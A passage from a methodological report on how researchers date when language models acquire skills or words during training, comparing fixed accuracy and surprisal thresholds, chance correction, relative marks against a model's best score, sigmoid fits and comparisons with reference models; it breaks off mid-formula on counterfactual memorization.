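A researcher can also set a fixed mark in nats, the unit of surprisal when the logarithm is natural. Such a mark sets a minimum probability for the correct token, with 0.69 nats corresponding to 50% and 0.11 nats to 90%. If the correct token's surprisal is below 0.69 nats, it has more probability than all the other tokens together, so it must be the model's first choice.

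The guarantee doesn't hold for averages. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 90% on nine questions and 0.1% on a tenth. It gets nine out of ten right, but its average surprisal is 0.79 nats, so it fails a mark of 0.69. Nats are also hard to compare between models that tokenize text differently, because one model may use a single token for an answer where another uses three. Billa's halfway mark for log probability is a relative threshold, not a fixed number of nats.

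*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) defines emergence as the first step at which the correct token is the model's most probable next token, so it needs no percentage. This criterion suits a single prompt, where the answer is either right or wrong, but the correct token can have a low probability and still pass if the remaining probability is spread over many other tokens. The paper estimates the step of emergence as the midpoint between the first checkpoint that passes and the one before it, so the error from checkpoint spacing is at most half the gap.

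### Correcting for guessing

A simple formula adjusts accuracy for the chance level. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance level of $c$. Its expected score is $s = k + (1-k)c$, and solving for $k$ gives the usual correction:

$$k = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

A model with 60% accuracy on a two-choice test has a corrected score of $(0.60 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.20$. A model with 60% accuracy on a four-choice test has a corrected score of $(0.60 - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25) = 0.47$. If the assumption behind the formula holds, the second model has learned more than twice as large a share of the answers as the first.

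Running the formula backwards shows what raw accuracy each kind of test needs for the same corrected mark:

| Corrected mark | Two choices | Four choices | Open answer (chance near zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 92.5% | 90% |

The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, which is crude. A model may know enough to rule out two of four options, or it may have a bias that takes its score below chance and makes the corrected score negative. The correction makes scores from different tests more comparable, but $k$ is the share of known answers only when the assumption holds.

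The chance level also depends on the kind of guessing assumed. In Billa's number-comparison task, the model has to answer "LESS", "EQUAL" or "GREATER". Picking one of the three at random scores 33% on average. Always answering "GREATER" scores about 49% if the two-digit numbers are drawn evenly, because two such numbers are rarely equal. Corrected for chance, an accuracy of 60% becomes 0.21 with the 49% chance level and 0.40 with the 33% one.

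This makes some of Billa's dates doubtful, because the 50% mark is barely above that score, and for parity (whether a string has an odd or even number of ones) it is exactly chance. One-digit numbers should be the easiest to compare, yet five of the six models reached the mark later on them than on two-digit numbers, and the sixth reached it at the same step. The low mark could explain this. One-digit numbers are equal more often, so always giving the same answer scores only about 45% on them, and a model has to learn more to pass. Some of the early dates may show little more than when the model learned which words count as answers. The problem matters less for addition and multiplication, where a blind guess is rarely right.

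Correcting for chance also can't make different forms of a test interchangeable. In OLMo 2 7B, *From Copying to Composition* dates one test of in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt) at 1,464 billion tokens when the model chooses among four answers and 3,586 billion when it has to write the exact answer. In a version of the task with a different coding scheme, the two dates were 143 and 131 billion. Chance levels alone can't explain why the gap is so large in one version and nearly absent in the other.

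### Ninety per cent or first use?

Researchers who study language learning have faced the same choice since at least the 1970s. The psychologist Roger Brown needed a rule for when a child had acquired a piece of grammar, such as the plural "-s". The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) gives the example "Daddy have tools", which has the correct plural despite the wrong verb form.

Brown's 1973 criterion followed earlier work by Cazden. As Meisel, Clahsen and Pienemann (1981) report in *On Determining Developmental Stages in Natural Second Language Acquisition*, the child had to use the form correctly in 90% of its obligatory contexts (the places where the grammar requires it) in three successive recordings, each with at least five such contexts. In language-model terms, this is a fixed threshold with a sustained crossing and a minimum number of test items. In a recording with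 only five contexts, the child has to get all five right, because four would be only 80%.

Meisel and colleagues argued that the 90% criterion works less well for second languages. Sometimes there was too little speech to apply it, and Cazden and colleagues often found fewer than five contexts for a feature that a learner was using perfectly. The criterion also credits learners only for standard usage. One learner, Alberto, said "is" where English requires "are", and an analysis based on the criterion credited him with almost no auxiliary verbs. Meisel and colleagues thought he had a rather elaborate auxiliary system but chose the wrong forms within it.

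They object more broadly that errors measure difficulty, which need not match the order of learning. A learner may start using a hard structure early and make mistakes with it for a long time, but start using an easier one later and get it right almost from the start. Accuracy can also get worse before it improves. In one study they cite, a learner's verb errors rose sharply between three and a half and five months, then fell almost to zero.

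The main alternative is an emergence criterion, which dates the acquisition of a structure from its first productive use. *Acquisition Sequences and Definition of Linguistic Categories* (Pallotti and Peloso, 2008) quotes Pienemann's definition of emergence as the point at which certain skills "have, in principle, been attained". In the paper's example, a learner of Swedish uses the ending "-a" for all plural adjectives and no ending for all singular ones. Swedish has more complicated rules for the singular, so the learner makes many mistakes but clearly distinguishes singular from plural. An accuracy criterion could miss this distinction for a long time.

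The emergence criterion appeals to researchers who think that learning a language means acquiring a series of mental procedures. Pienemann and Lenzing (2025) argue in *Processability Theory* that learners can acquire only the forms they can process, and that each procedure depends on earlier ones. For example, a speaker has to identify a word as a noun before building a noun phrase around it. On this theory, a learner's first productive use of a procedure shows that it is available, however often the learner misapplies it afterwards.

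But an emergence criterion needs a threshold too. Some researchers accept a single use, which could be a memorised phrase, while others require several uses with different words or endings. Pallotti (2007) proposed explicit rules for this reason in *An operational definition of the emergence criterion*, and Pallotti and Peloso report that different versions of the criterion can slightly change the order of acquisition. Hatch and Farhady, whom they cite, found that accuracy marks of 60% and 80% also led to different orders. This happens when one skill starts early and improves slowly while another starts late and improves fast.

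The distinction applies to language models better than the criteria do. A researcher can write hundreds of test sentences for a model, so a shortage of contexts is rarely a problem. But a model can pass a multiple-choice question by luck, so an emergence criterion for models has to be set above chance. The demand for varied words is worth keeping, because a model that inflects many different verbs slightly better than chance gives better evidence of a general rule than one that gets a handful of common verbs right.

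### Testing whether the mark matters

A researcher who can't justify one exact mark can try several and check whether the conclusion changes. Billa did this for the claim that the effective dimensions of a model's activations collapse before it acquires a hard task (addition, modular arithmetic or multiplication). Billa tried accuracy marks from 0.3 to 0.7 and required the score to hold for 3, 5 or 10 checkpoints. The collapse came first for every hard task under every setting. For easy tasks, the choice of mark changed which ones fit the claim, because a low mark sometimes put acquisition before the lowest point of the collapse.

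The test shows that the result for hard tasks, that the collapse comes before acquisition, doesn't depend on setting the pass mark at exactly 50%. Only the marks below 50% could have overturned this result, because raising the mark or lengthening the window can only make acquisition later. The result held at the lower marks too, which is unsurprising given how early the collapse comes.

The 100% figure also needs qualifying, because another table in Billa's preprint, using the standard 50% mark, gives 89% for the models with 25 and 85 million parameters. One exception among nine combinations of hard task and level would produce that figure.

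The test also doesn't show that the dates are stable. A task could reach 30% at step 3,000 and 70% at step 12,000 without affecting Billa's result, since both dates fall after the collapse. A claim about which of two tasks comes first could easily depend on the mark, and this test wouldn't reveal that. Nor does it establish whether 50% is a good definition of being able to do a task.

Liu, Sun and colleagues checked order more directly. They ranked tasks by acquisition time in each model and calculated how well the rankings agreed across 36 pairs of models, using a correlation that equals 1 for identical rankings. The average was 0.86 with a pass mark of 50% and 0.79 with a pass mark of 80% held for three checkpoints. Models agree well under both rules, but the drop could come from the higher mark, the longer hold or both. The correlations also compare different models, so they don't show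 whether each model's own order changed between the two marks.

### Marks that a model cannot reach

The main objection to fixed thresholds is that any number is arbitrary, and some models will never reach it however much they learn. Billa's smallest model never reached 50% on the hardest multiplication problems in 100,000 steps. Under a fixed 50% threshold, such a model has no recorded learning step, even if its accuracy rose from zero to just below 50%. The largest model has none for this task either, but Billa stopped training it at step 18,000, and the models that did learn the task needed at least 43,000 steps. An analysis that labels both models "not learned" hides this difference in training length.

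Liu, Sun and colleagues left out Pythia models smaller than 410 million parameters because those models performed too poorly. For the rest, they gave any task that a model hadn't passed within a trillion tokens a nominal date of 1,001 billion tokens. This keeps unlearned tasks in the ranking but ties them all for last place. If two models fail the same tasks, their rankings match at the bottom, which can raise their correlation without any evidence of when they learn those tasks.

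Errors in the test have a similar effect. If 12% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores 88% and cannot reach a mark of 90%. It can reach 85%, but that mark is so close to its maximum score that a small change in the score greatly changes the date at which it passes. Researchers using a mastery criterion should therefore check the answer key first, or set the mark well below the best score that the key allows.

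A fixed mark means the same thing for every model if they all answer the same questions, asked in the same way. A mark set as a share of each model's own best score differs between models, and Liu, Sun and colleagues found much less agreement about order when they used one. When the purpose is to compare models, this seems a good enough reason to accept some arbitrariness in a fixed mark, provided that all the models have a realistic chance of reaching it.

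Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest that a model passes a fixed mark above chance when the underlying computation starts to work, plausibly because the model has formed a circuit for the task. Accuracy alone can't confirm this hypothesis about the model's internals. If accuracy on a skill reaches 50% long before it reaches 80%, the two marks can't both show when the computation starts to work.

On some of their tasks, a 50% mark also fails to meet their condition that the mark be above chance. Three of the logic tasks have 12 questions each, with answers such as "True" or "False". Once a model has picked up that format, guessing gives it a 39% chance of getting the seven or more correct answers needed to exceed 50%. Exceeding 80% takes ten correct answers, which guessing achieves only 2% of the time.

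## Can a model be judged against its own best score?

A relative threshold is based on a model's own training run, so even a model too weak to reach a fixed threshold will reach the relative one at some point. Liu and colleagues (2021) used relative thresholds to date all their results. Their measure, Learning Progress-x%, is the number of updates a model needs to reach a score of $xM$, where $M$ is its maximum score across all checkpoints and $x$ is 0.90, 0.95 or 0.97.

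The plotted curves are smoothed, but the dates were calculated from the raw scores. The table gives the 97% dates as shares of the million-step run.

| Test | Share of training needed to reach 97% of the best score |
|---|---|
| CoLA (is this sentence acceptable?), after fine-tuning | 16% |
| LKT, linear classifiers for linguistic labels | 20% |
| SST-2 (is this film review positive?), after fine-tuning | 32% |
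| BLiMP, pairs of good and bad sentences | 36% |
| Most of the factual and commonsense tests in LAMA and CAT | over half |

The fine-tuning dates are coarse because Liu and colleagues fine-tuned only 14 of their checkpoints. The dates for LKT and BLiMP come from average curves. The model reached 97% on most BLiMP tests, including subject-verb agreement, about as fast as on LKT or faster, so the 36% reflects a minority of slower tests.

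These dates show when the model had nearly reached its best performance, which is what an engineer needs to know when deciding how much more training is worth paying for. Liu and colleagues note that "learning" a task here is relative to their own model's best performance.

### A share of the maximum or a share of the gain?

Liu and colleagues define their measure as a share of the maximum, but they also write that 97% of the *improvement* on LKT came within the first 20% of training. The two shares are equal only if the score starts at zero. Elsewhere they give results on other tasks for the same 20% of training as shares of the best performance, so the 97% is probably a share of the maximum too.

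A share of the gain counts only the progress above the chance level $c$. A model that scores $xM$ has made this share of its total gain:

$$g = \frac{xM - c}{M - c}$$

Suppose a model's best score on a two-choice test is 60%. Random guessing would score 50%, which is already 83% of that best score. Reaching 90% of the best score means scoring 54%, which is only $(0.54 - 0.50)/(0.60 - 0.50) = 40\%$ of the model's eventual gain over chance.

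| Test | Chance | Best score | Guessing, as a share of the best score | Gain needed for the 90% mark | Gain needed for the 97% mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 0% | 40% | 0% | 90% | 97% |
| Four choices | 25% | 40% | 63% | 73% | 92% |
| Two choices, learned well | 50% | 90% | 56% | 78% | 93% |
| Two choices, learned poorly | 50% | 60% | 83% | 40% | 82% |
| Two choices, hardly learned | 50% | 52% | 96% | none | 22% |

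In the last row the 90% mark is 46.8%, which is below chance, so an untrained model would probably pass it. The problem is worst for the skills a model has learned least, so these tend to get early learning dates. Liu and colleagues' strictest mark, 97%, is much safer than 90% but doesn't remove the problem.

The difference also affects comparisons between kinds of knowledge. Guessing almost never succeeds on LAMA, so the 97% mark requires 97% of the gain. On BLiMP, where guessing scores 50%, the same mark might require about 93%. If a score covers the same fraction of the remaining distance to its ceiling in every thousand steps, it needs about 30% more steps to complete 97% of the gain than to complete 93%. The model could therefore seem to learn facts more slowly than grammar even if the two curves had the same shape. This can't be the whole explanation for Liu and colleagues' result,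 because the model was also slow on CAT, where guessing earns credit too.

For a structural probe, the gain should start from the untrained model's score, which can already be well above blind guessing.

### Age of acquisition

A surprisal threshold has to be a share of the model's total improvement, because surprisal falls as the model improves and starts far from zero. Chang and Bergen (2021) used such a threshold in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* to identify when a model learned individual words. They borrowed the term "age of acquisition" from research on children, where it means the age at which half of children produce a word.

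They trained four models for a million steps each: two transformers modelled on GPT-2 and BERT, and two older recurrent networks known as LSTMs. They then followed 611 words from a standard checklist of children's early vocabulary. At about 200 points in training, they measured each word's average surprisal over as many as 512 occurrences in text that the model hadn't trained on. To smooth the curve, they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that falls from one level to another. The pass mark for a word $w$ is halfway between chance and the lowest surprisal that the model reaches for that word:

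$$\theta_w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{\text{chance}} + \min_t s_w(t)\right)$$

The age of acquisition is the training step at which the fitted curve crosses this mark, on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

A good reason to give each word its own threshold is that some words are hard to predict however good the model is, because the context leaves several possibilities open. In one of the LSTMs, the surprisal of "for" starts at 14.9 bits and never goes below 4.4. With a fixed threshold of 3 bits, "for" would never count as learned, even though the model might be predicting it about as well as a model of that kind can.

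But the halfway mark is lenient, as it was in Billa's experiments. For the word "for", it is 9.65 bits, or a typical probability of about 1 in 800. That is 38 times chance, but the model's best is another 38 times higher. "For" makes up much more than one in 800 words of English text, so a model could pass by giving it the same probability everywhere, based on its overall frequency, without having learned anything about where it belongs.

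Chang and Bergen found that models do go through a stage like this. Early in training, the predictions of all four models moved towards raw word frequencies. They then moved towards the probabilities of word pairs before becoming more sensitive to the wider context. Frequent words can therefore pass the halfway mark during the first stage, while rare words pass it later.

The lenient mark may partly explain the strength of one of their main results, that a word's frequency alone accounted for 91 to 94% of the variation in its age of acquisition in the models, but only about 1% in children. Chang and Bergen repeated the analysis with the mark at every tenth of the gain, and nearly all the significant effects kept the same direction. At 90% of the gain, "for" would need a probability of about 1 in 44, which is probably too high to reach on frequency alone. So the finding that models learn frequent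 words earlier looks secure, but the check covered only the direction of the effects, not their size.

They also asked whether a word's lowest surprisal could stand in for its age of acquisition, which would let researchers use finished models instead of checkpoints. The two correlated strongly, at 0.88 to 0.92, but most of this came from word frequency. After adjusting for frequency, the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.46. Beyond the effect of frequency, then, how well a model finally predicts a word is a poor guide to when it learned the word.

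### One sigmoid or two?

The age of acquisition also depends on the fitted curve. Chang and Bergen considered using the sigmoid's midpoint, which would avoid calculating chance and minimum surprisal. This works only if the sigmoid's two end levels match the surprisal before and after training. For the word "for", the best-fitting sigmoid had an upper level of 156,753.5 bits, over ten thousand times the true starting value, because the data covered only the lower part of the curve. The midpoint put the age of acquisition at −9.6 on the logarithmic scale, or less than a billionth of a training step. Their main method prevents this by measuring the ends of the range from the data.

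Judging a model against its own best score doesn't help with the stage at which it predicts words by their frequency. Surprisal can fall to the level that frequency alone would give, stay there for a while, and then fall again as the model learns to use context. A single sigmoid has only one fall, so it tends to cut across the level stretch. If the pass mark is near that level, the estimated date of learning could fall almost anywhere along the stretch. A word with a minimum of 5 bits has its halfway mark at about 10 bits, which is also the surprisal that frequency alone gives to a word that makes up one token in a thousand. The curve can also rise for words rarer than chance, as it did at first for "lollipop", because the models were learning that the word almost never occurs.

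Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, saw the same plateau and judged a single sigmoid unreliable. They fitted a double sigmoid, which allows two falls with a level stretch between them. The height of the fitted plateau closely matched the surprisal they calculated from word frequency, which is good evidence that the extra fall is real and not just a more flexible curve fitting noise. The double sigmoid suited their runs of 10,000 steps, but they note that later work by Chang and colleagues used even more flexible functions for curves of up to a million steps.

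Ma and colleagues wanted to know whether a GPT-2 model learns words faster with a teacher. In one condition the model learned only from text. In the other, it also tried to continue sentences, saw a trained model's continuation of the same sentences, and received rewards for both. They trained five seeds of each and dated the words at ten marks, from 50 to 95% of the fall in surprisal. For common words in BabyLM, a small corpus with a high proportion of transcribed speech, the result depended heavily on the mark:

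| Mark | Text only | With a teacher | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the fall | about step 870 | about step 130 | 6.9 times |
| Average over marks from 50 to 95% | about step 1,510 | about step 890 | 1.7 times |
| 95% of the fall | – | – | roughly none |

A researcher would report a nearly sevenfold speed-up from the teacher using only the 50% mark, but no difference using only the 95% mark. The average is a reasonable summary, but the whole range is more informative because it shows that the teacher helps early and ordinary training then catches up. Ma and colleagues also warn that age of acquisition measures how fast a model learns a word, not how well.

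The single sigmoid remains in use. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fits one to each word's surprisal in GPT-2 models trained on 24 million words of speech to and by children. In this preprint, Frank is interested in the steepness of the curve more than its date. If the fitted sigmoid falls from $u$ to $\ell$, the share of the reduction still outstanding when surprisal is $s$ is

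$$p = \frac{s - \ell}{u - \ell}$$

$p$ is one minus the share of the gain, and the steepness measures how quickly $p$ shrinks as the training data grow. The steepness clustered around 1 in the models, while Frank's estimates for children's vocabulary, on a matching scale, averaged between 10.6 and 13.3 in five groups. Frank concludes that children, unlike models, get more and more out of each new piece of language.

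A single sigmoid fitted to two separate falls will be shallower than either of them, so the method could understate how steeply models learn. The conclusion probably still holds. Frank got similar values from a series of models, each trained to convergence on a different amount of data, and a separate analysis of average surprisal, which didn't fit sigmoids to individual words, also showed no acceleration.

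### When a flat curve doesn't mean that learning is over

A best score is most meaningful when the model has reached saturation, the state in which further training no longer raises the score appreciably. On a learning curve, saturation appears as a flat stretch. A simple test for it is whether the score rises by less than some small amount $\varepsilon$ over the next $w$ steps:

$$s(t + w) - s(t) < \varepsilon$$

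Researchers have to choose both numbers, and in many studies they judge saturation by eye instead. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) probed checkpoints of a RoBERTa model and plotted how far each score fell below the best checkpoint's, at around 450 passes through the data. They write that probes for syntax, such as part-of-speech tagging, "seem to reach the top probing performance" within 30 to 60 passes, while probes for meaning, such as labelling named entities, keep improving. This order agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that models learn grammar early. But without a stated $\varepsilon$, another reader of the same plot could reasonably choose a different saturation point.

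A curve can also be flat simply because learning hasn't started. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* tracks how much better Pythia models predict a random sequence of tokens the second time it appears. The preprint reports an advantage of 0.022 nats after 1.07 billion tokens and 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint tested. The score had been flat because the models couldn't yet copy the sequence. A flat stretch at chance is therefore no evidence of saturation, and researchers should at least check that the score has risen before it levels off.

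Even then, the plateau may be temporary. The surprisal curves of individual words level off for a time at the value predicted by word frequency alone, and some skills get worse before they improve again. On Antonym Negation, one of Liu and colleagues' reasoning tests, RoBERTa had to choose between "not" and "really" in sentences such as "It was ___ hot, it was really cold". Its score rose rapidly, fell until halfway through training, and began to rise again towards the end. A researcher who stopped training halfway would have taken the early peak for the model's best score.

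The training loss can mislead in the same way. In a pilot study by Liu and colleagues, the loss began to level off at 50,000 steps, 5% of the way through the run. BLiMP took seven times as long to reach its 97% mark, and most of the factual tests took at least ten times as long. The loss is an average over all tokens, so a skill that affects few of them can improve a lot while the loss barely changes.

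The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, could also explain why a score levels off. Liu and colleagues raised it over the first 10,000 steps and then lowered it for the rest of the run. If they lowered it in a straight line to zero, the rate at step 900,000 would be about a tenth of its peak. A score could level off then because the weights have almost stopped changing, even if the model could still learn more from the data. This is less of a worry for the grammar results, because the rate would still have been at about 80% of its peak when LKT reached its 97% mark and 65% when BLiMP did. It matters more for a curve that flattens near the end of the run. A researcher could test whether such a model had finished learning by restarting it from a late checkpoint with a higher learning rate.

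### The date can move when the run gets longer

If the score is still rising when training stops, the maximum is just the score at the end, and a longer run would have a higher one. Take the made-up model from the start of this report, which scored 50, 53, 66, 76, 71, 79, 84 and 86% at steps that doubled from 1,000 to 128,000, and date it at 95% of its best score:

| Run ends at step | Best score | Pass mark | Acquisition time |
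|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 79% | 75.1% | step 8,000 |
| 128,000 | 86% | 81.7% | step 64,000 |
| 256,000, with a final score of 90% | 90% | 85.5% | step 128,000 |

The scores at the shared checkpoints are identical, and only the researcher's stopping point differs. Under a fixed threshold of 75%, the learning point is step 8,000 in every case.

The effect is strongest when a score rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the rise begins at step $t_0$ and the run ends at step $t_{\text{end}}$, the model completes a share $g$ of its gain at

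$$t_g = t_0 \left(\frac{t_{\text{end}}}{t_0}\right)^{g}$$

If a score rises from zero at step 1,000 in proportion to the logarithm of the step count, it reaches 97% of its best value at about step 813,000 in a run of one million steps and at about step 7.6 million in a run of ten million. That is 81% of the way through the first run and 76% of the way through the second, so the step at which the score crosses the threshold depends mostly on when training ends. Liu and colleagues report that most factual and commonsense tests needed over half of training. Some of those figures may show little more than that the scores were still rising when the run stopped, as they were on SQuAD and ConceptNet.

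When a curve has really levelled off, by contrast, a longer run doesn't change its date in steps but shrinks its share of training. BLiMP's 36% would become 18% in a run twice as long, if the longer run followed the same path and the score rose no further. Shares of training are therefore hard to compare between studies. Nikoulina and colleagues' 30 to 60 passes are 7 to 13% of the way to their best checkpoint, but Liu and colleagues' whole run made fewer than three passes over a much larger body of text. Dates in steps or tokens at least describe the same amount of training whenever the run stops.

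A longer run usually has a different learning-rate schedule, because the rate falls more slowly when there are more steps. Its early checkpoints may therefore differ from those of a shorter run, so the two runs can cross even a fixed threshold at different steps.

### When the best score is an accident

A threshold set as a share of the model's best score always gives a date for learning, even on a test where the model learns nothing, because the checkpoint with the best score passes by definition. On Always Never, a reasoning test with questions such as how often a chicken has horns, Liu and colleagues' RoBERTa got its best score at initialisation and mostly got worse from there. By their measure, it reached 90, 95 and 97% of its maximum at step 0, which makes this look like the skill it learned fastest. An untrained model may happen to favour one of the five answers, and will score well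 if that answer is often correct.

On another reasoning test, Object Comparison, the same model did no better than guessing, yet the formula still produces a date. Suppose a model's scores at 62 checkpoints vary around a chance level of 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Its best score will typically be between 54 and 55%, and 97% of that is about 53%. Each checkpoint has roughly a 7% chance of reaching this threshold, so the date is random. A researcher can prevent this by first requiring the best score to be clearly above both chance and the untrained model's score.

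That requirement doesn't help when a model has learned the skill but a single outlier sets its maximum score. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Gunner Howe had committed in advance to dating each skill to the point where its score reached 50% of the run's maximum. A late outlier in one set of Pythia checkpoints made this rule fail. The same kind of rule had already failed in Howe's experiments on grokking, in which small models suddenly generalise long after memorising their training examples. After the second failure, Howe switched to absolute criteria throughout.

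The highest copying score is 9.7 nats, so a threshold of half the maximum is 4.85 nats, and the jump to 9.7 passes easily. If a single later checkpoint had scored 20 nats, the threshold would have risen to 10 and the same jump would have failed, even with identical early checkpoints. An outlier can also distort the first crossing of a fixed threshold, but only if it comes before the true crossing. When the threshold is a share of the maximum, an outlier at any point in the run can change the result.

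A researcher could keep relative thresholds but replace the maximum with, for example, the median of the last ten checkpoints, which a single outlier would hardly affect. This works if the model keeps the skill until the end of training. Howe's small models instead had to reach a fixed advantage of 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations. The choice of a fixed mark matters little on a curve like this one, because the score goes from almost zero to 9.7 in a single interval and any mark in between gives the same date. Facts that a model learns gradually over half a million steps have no such jump, so every choice of mark, fixed or relative, gives a different date.

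## Can a model be judged against another model?

A share of a model's own best score doesn't reveal whether that best score was any good. To find out, a researcher needs another standard. Researchers use at least four kinds of reference, and each answers a different question:

| Reference | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| An untrained model, or plain word vectors | Did pretraining add anything? |
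| The run's own final checkpoint | Has the model settled? |
| An independently trained model | Has the model reached a known standard? |
| A model trained without the relevant text | Did that text cause the knowledge? |

### Did pretraining add anything?

Liu and colleagues compared their RoBERTa checkpoints with random guessing and with two sets of word vectors in which a word has the same vector in every sentence. The first set gave each distinct word a random vector, so a linear classifier trained on it can learn only which label each word usually has. The second set came from GloVe, an older method that computes vectors from how often words occur near each other. These vectors carry information about a word's typical use.

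If a checkpoint beats guessing but not random word vectors, the probe could have got its score by memorising words. If the checkpoint beats both random vectors and GloVe, its activations probably contain information about the word that is specific to its sentence. Word vectors can serve as references only for structural probes, because behavioural probes don't train a classifier.

The untrained model at step 0 of the same run is another useful reference, because even an untrained network mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, probed BERT models with five seeds for nine tasks. The untrained models scored above 60% on parts of speech and on coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The score was F1, which balances missed labels against false ones.

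They also measured the description length of the labels at each checkpoint as a percentage of its value at step 0. The part-of-speech score had almost levelled off by step 10,000 of 2 million, but the description length kept shrinking. Many tasks were close to their final level by step 20,000, the first public checkpoint after initialisation, so the team trained its own models to cover the earlier steps. Beating an untrained model is therefore a sign that learning has begun, and it can happen very early in a run.

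### Has the model reached a known standard?

Liu and colleagues also tested the released version of RoBERTa, to check that their own pretraining had worked. Their run ended close to the published results on the structural probes for grammar, but noticeably lower on some factual and commonsense tests. If they had counted a skill as learned only when their model matched the released one, the skills measured by those lower-scoring tests would have had no acquisition time.

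They suspect that differences in their training setup caused the gaps. They used smaller updates. They couldn't obtain the original 76 GB news collection, so they used 120 GB from a similar one. They also fixed the blanked-out words in advance, where the original procedure chose new ones during training. They doubt that the blanking mattered much, because the run made fewer than three passes over the text. But they didn't test these differences one at a time, so the cause is uncertain. An independently trained reference usually differs from the model in several ways at once, so a gap between them doesn't show that the model needs more training.

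Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, used the released RoBERTa to set the top of a scale. They compared it with twelve RoBERTa models trained on much less text (three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words) and with three untrained ones. The released model had trained on about 30 billion words. For each probing task, they rescaled the scores as

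$$g = \frac{s - s_{\text{worst}}}{s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{worst}}}$$

where $s_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest score of any model, usually an untrained one, and $s_{\text{best}}$ is the highest, usually that of the released RoBERTa. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the rescaled scores against the logarithm of corpus size.

About 10 million words were enough for 90% of the improvement on the syntactic tasks, and under 20 million were enough across all ten tasks. The curve for tasks about meaning was still rising slightly after 100 million words. Scores on the Winograd task, which requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, rose significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

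Each point on the curve is a finished model, so these figures don't refer to stages of a single training run. The horizontal axis shows how much distinct text each model had, regardless of how many times it went over that text. The rescaling also gives every task the same weight in the average, so a task on which RoBERTa beats an untrained model by 3 points counts as much as one where the gap is 40.

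The choice of reference also affects how complete the learning looks. On the grammar test BLiMP, where Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues left the scores unscaled, models trained on 100 million words came within 9 points of human accuracy. The additional data used to train the released RoBERTa model added only 6 points. The 100-million-word models therefore look closer to complete when judged against RoBERTa than against humans.

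A model can also match the reference on a probe without using the information in the same way. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) found that RoBERTa models began to favour linguistic features over superficial ones between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining data, although a probe could decode many of those features after far fewer words. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues estimated a similar delay for SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that require fine-tuning, with scores on most tasks rising fastest after 1 billion words.

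### Comparing activations instead of scores

A researcher can also compare the activations of two models directly. One method is singular vector canonical correlation analysis, introduced in *SVCCA* (2017). The researcher runs the same text through both models and records a layer's activations for every word. A singular value decomposition then reduces each set of activations to the directions that account for most of its variance, typically 99%. Canonical correlation analysis finds a direction in each set such that the two correlate as strongly as possible across the words, then finds the next such pair, and so on. The similarity score is the average correlation:

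$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{1}{\min(m_1, m_2)} \sum_i \rho_i$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the correlation of the $i$-th pair of directions, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the sizes of the two layers. Because the analysis picks the best-matching directions, two models can score highly even if they hold the same information in different neurons.

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, applied this method to a two-layer recurrent model during 50 training passes over about 227 million tokens of Wikipedia. After every pass, they compared its activations with those of the final model. The upper layer approached its final state slightly before the lower one.

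A curve of this kind has to end at 1, even if the researcher stops training far too early, because the last comparison is between the final model and itself. It can therefore show when a layer stops changing, but not whether the model has learned anything useful by then. The same limit applies to Shirin Abkenar and colleagues' dates for word meaning, which depend on how closely each embedding resembles its final state.

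Saphra and Lopez also trained a second model with the same architecture and data but different initial weights. The first model's similarity to the fully trained second model rose during training but peaked at about 0.64, which is a more realistic ceiling than 1 for comparisons between separate models.

To study particular kinds of knowledge, Saphra and Lopez compared the language model with networks trained to predict a label for the next word, such as its part of speech or its topic (the Wikipedia article it came from). The language model's recurrent layers most resembled the part-of-speech network, while similarity to the topic network took longest to stabilise. They conclude that the model learns parts of speech before topic.

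The evidence about topic is weak, however. The baseline was the same set of networks trained on shuffled labels, and the language model resembled the shuffled topic network more than the one trained on real labels. The real topic network was also only 36% accurate, though that is well above chance for 100 articles. At the embedding layer, the language model became less similar to all the label-predicting networks as it improved. Similarity can therefore fall while a model learns, because the model may be replacing simple features with ones better suited to its own task.

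Models can also have nearly equal scores and very different activations. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used each probe to identify a subspace, the set of directions in which a model encodes the relevant information. Scores differed little between seeds, but the subspaces were more than 80 degrees apart, where 90 would mean no overlap. Some of this difference is expected, because separately initialised networks need not use the same coordinates, and even a simple rotation between them increases the angle. Models that shared their initial weights but trained on slightly different data were only about 60 degrees apart. Similar activations can therefore reflect shared initial weights as well as shared knowledge.

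Two models can also have a high similarity score but differ in a particular skill. If a layer in one model matches a layer in the other perfectly in 198 of 200 directions and not at all in the other two, their average correlation is 0.99. A skill that depends on those two directions could still be present in one model and missing from the other. A high similarity score therefore can't replace a test of the skill itself in determining when a model learned it.

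### Leaving out the relevant text

Suppose a model can complete a sentence from a news article. It may have learned the sentence from that article, from copies elsewhere, or from general patterns of English. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, separate these possibilities by comparing models trained with and without the article. For a training algorithm $A$, a text $x$ and random subsets $S$ of the training data, they define

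$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(A(S), x)]$$

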